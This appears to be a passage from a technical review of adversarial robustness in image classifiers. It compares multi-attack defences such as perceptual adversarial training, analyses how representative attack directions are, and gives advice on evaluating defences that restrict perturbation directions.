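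The next table gives their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The spatial attack moves parts of the image slightly, and the colour attack shifts its colours. The last column counts only images on which all four attacks failed.

| Training attack | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.0 | Spatial | Colour | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
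| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Colour | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst of the four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| PAT, own activations | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

Robustness can carry over from one kind of attack to another but not the other way around. Training on ℓ∞ attacks gave 54.5% accuracy against the colour attack, but training on the colour attack gave only 8.5% against ℓ∞ attacks. This is probably because a slight colour shift is also a small change to every pixel, whereas most small pixel changes are not consistent colour shifts.

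PAT with AlexNet was the most robust to the four attacks combined, although it had trained on none of them. Its clean accuracy was 15.2 points lower than that of ℓ∞ training, and its accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks was 20.3 points lower. PAT with the classifier's own activations was about as robust as training on the worst of the four attacks, and took a quarter of the time to train. On ImageNet-100, protecting against more kinds of attack lowered clean accuracy less. PAT's accuracy against five attacks combined was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training, and its clean accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 75.3%.

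Later work has not solved the problem. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that REx, a method that trains on several attacks, also improves robustness to attacks outside the training set, though it often slightly lowers accuracy under the weakest attacks. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defences against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but every defence did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. That result depends partly on how strong the strongest attacks are, but a defence with high average robustness can still fail completely against a particular attack.

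### Between the worst direction and random noise

A network can withstand random noise and still fail under an attack of the same size. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, measured what happens between these extremes. Let v be the direction of a perturbation found by an attack, scaled to length 1, and let z be random normal noise in all D input values. Rossolini formed the sum

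κv + z

and rescaled it to the size of the original perturbation. When κ is zero, the result is pure noise. As κ grows, it approaches the attack. Its cosine similarity to v is about κ/√(D + κ²).

The table gives results for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 8/255. The last column is calculated from the formula above, which is only approximate under the ℓ∞ rule.

| Attack | Success of the attack itself | Success at κ ≈ 20 | κ needed for 25% success | Cosine similarity at that κ |
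|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 | 0.39 |
| One gradient step | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 | 0.08 |
| Rossolini's attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 | 0.07 |

PGD is the most successful attack, but its success rate is the least representative of nearby directions. A perturbation must point fairly close to PGD's direction to succeed even a quarter of the time. The one-step attack succeeds on fewer images, but perturbations only loosely aligned with it often work. Rossolini's own attack averages gradients over noisy copies of the perturbation to search for directions whose neighbours also cause errors.

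For a linear classifier, a perturbation with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the weight vector lowers the margin one tenth as much as a perturbation of the same size along the weight vector. It still succeeds if the full attack was more than ten times as strong as necessary. These success rates therefore depend on how far the attack exceeds the strength it needs, as well as on how narrow the vulnerable region is. The main experiments used networks without adversarial training, so they don't show whether adversarial training changes the pattern.

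### When the data change after training

Pixel training can also affect how well a network performs on data that differs from its training data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies training data with a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature, such as the background of a bird photograph, that usually does. In the test data, the spurious feature matches the label only half the time.

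The method trains a linear classifier, perturbs the training data once against it, and trains a second classifier on the perturbed data. The effect depends on which feature separates the classes better. As an example with invented numbers, suppose both features in the model have variance 1 and match the label almost perfectly in training. The best classifier then weights each feature in proportion to its mean.

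If the core feature has mean 1 and the spurious feature has mean 2, the ordinary weights have a ratio of 1 to 2. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.5 lowers the means to 0.5 and 1.5, so the ratio becomes 1 to 3. The resulting classifier relies more on the spurious feature, and its accuracy on the test data falls from 53.9% to 52.2%. If the core feature has mean 2 and the spurious feature has mean 1, the same perturbation makes the classifier rely more on the core feature, and accuracy rises from 94.9% to 96.5%. An ℓ2 perturbation lowers both means in the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change.

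Wang and colleagues also found that small ℓ∞ perturbations can help when the spurious feature matches the label less often in training, but they found no consistent gain from ℓ2 perturbations. Ordinary adversarial training, with new perturbations at every step, gave similar results. However, all their experiments used linear classifiers on artificial data with two features. The harmful case resembles Clarysse and colleagues' result, in which weakening the evidence for the class made accidental background differences look more useful.

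### How to test a defence that restricts the direction

These results suggest testing such a defence with attacks in the full perturbation set as well as the restricted one. The latent-trained MNIST network of Xiao and colleagues had 96.78% accuracy under latent attack but 2.11% under pixel attack, so testing it with latent attacks alone would have made it look very robust.

Testing a network against both restricted and unrestricted perturbations can also expose a faulty attack. If the restricted set lies inside the full set, the budget is the same, and both attacks find the worst perturbation, accuracy can't be lower under the restricted attack. Xiao and colleagues report 73.22% accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under an unrestricted ℓ2 attack, but only 58.74% and 66.43% when they confined the attack to 1,000 dimensions. Unless the budgets differed, either the unrestricted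 attack missed many perturbations that fool the network or some of the figures are wrong.

The attacker should also know how the defence works. Jetley and colleagues' image resizing, for example, gave no protection against an attack confined to the directions it preserved. The attacker has to account for any processing the defence applies to the image before classifying it. When a defence changes only the training, the attacker should still concentrate on the directions that the training left out.

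A low success rate may only mean that the attack is weak. Laidlaw and colleagues tested one ImageNet-100 network against two attacks with the same perceptual limit. The network's accuracy was 29.2% under the weaker attack and 2.4% under the stronger one.

A defence can also mask its gradients, leaving them too small or misleading for an attack to follow, so several gradient-based attacks may fail together. The tests should therefore include attacks that need no gradients and perturbations computed against other networks, which exposed the false robustness of the *SOAR* network. Testing an undefended network also helps check the attack's strength, because accuracy usually falls to near zero. In Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the undefended network kept 5.39% accuracy under PGD, so their attack was probably not at full strength.

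A single pair of accuracies is not enough to compare two defences. On CIFAR-10, one version of PAT reached 82.4% clean and 21.9% combined robust accuracy, while the other reached 71.6% and 27.8%. Neither is better on both measures, so comparing them requires the whole trade-off curve, alongside the curve for ordinary adversarial training at several smaller budgets. The comparison also depends on the budget used in testing. A defence such as SIP-AT can be more accurate than PGD training against very small perturbations and less accurate against larger ones. Dai and colleagues propose measuring this by the largest change in accuracy per unit of attack strength close to the attacks used in training.

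Finally, designers should state which attackers would be limited to the chosen directions. Dunn and colleagues point out that an attacker may need write access to a model's inputs to present a semantically perturbed image. Someone with that access could change any pixel, so robustness to semantic changes alone would not stop them. Semantic tests are more useful for changes that nobody chooses, such as new lighting or an unusual pose.

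A fixed processing step such as shrinking an image can limit every attacker, because it removes fine detail regardless of who added it. The relevant figure is then robust accuracy against attacks confined to the remaining directions. Random sensor noise needs a different test because nobody chooses its direction. PGD fooled Rossolini's ResNet-50 on every image, but perturbations only slightly aligned with the attack fooled it about 3% of the time, so PGD's success rate would greatly overstate the risk from noise.
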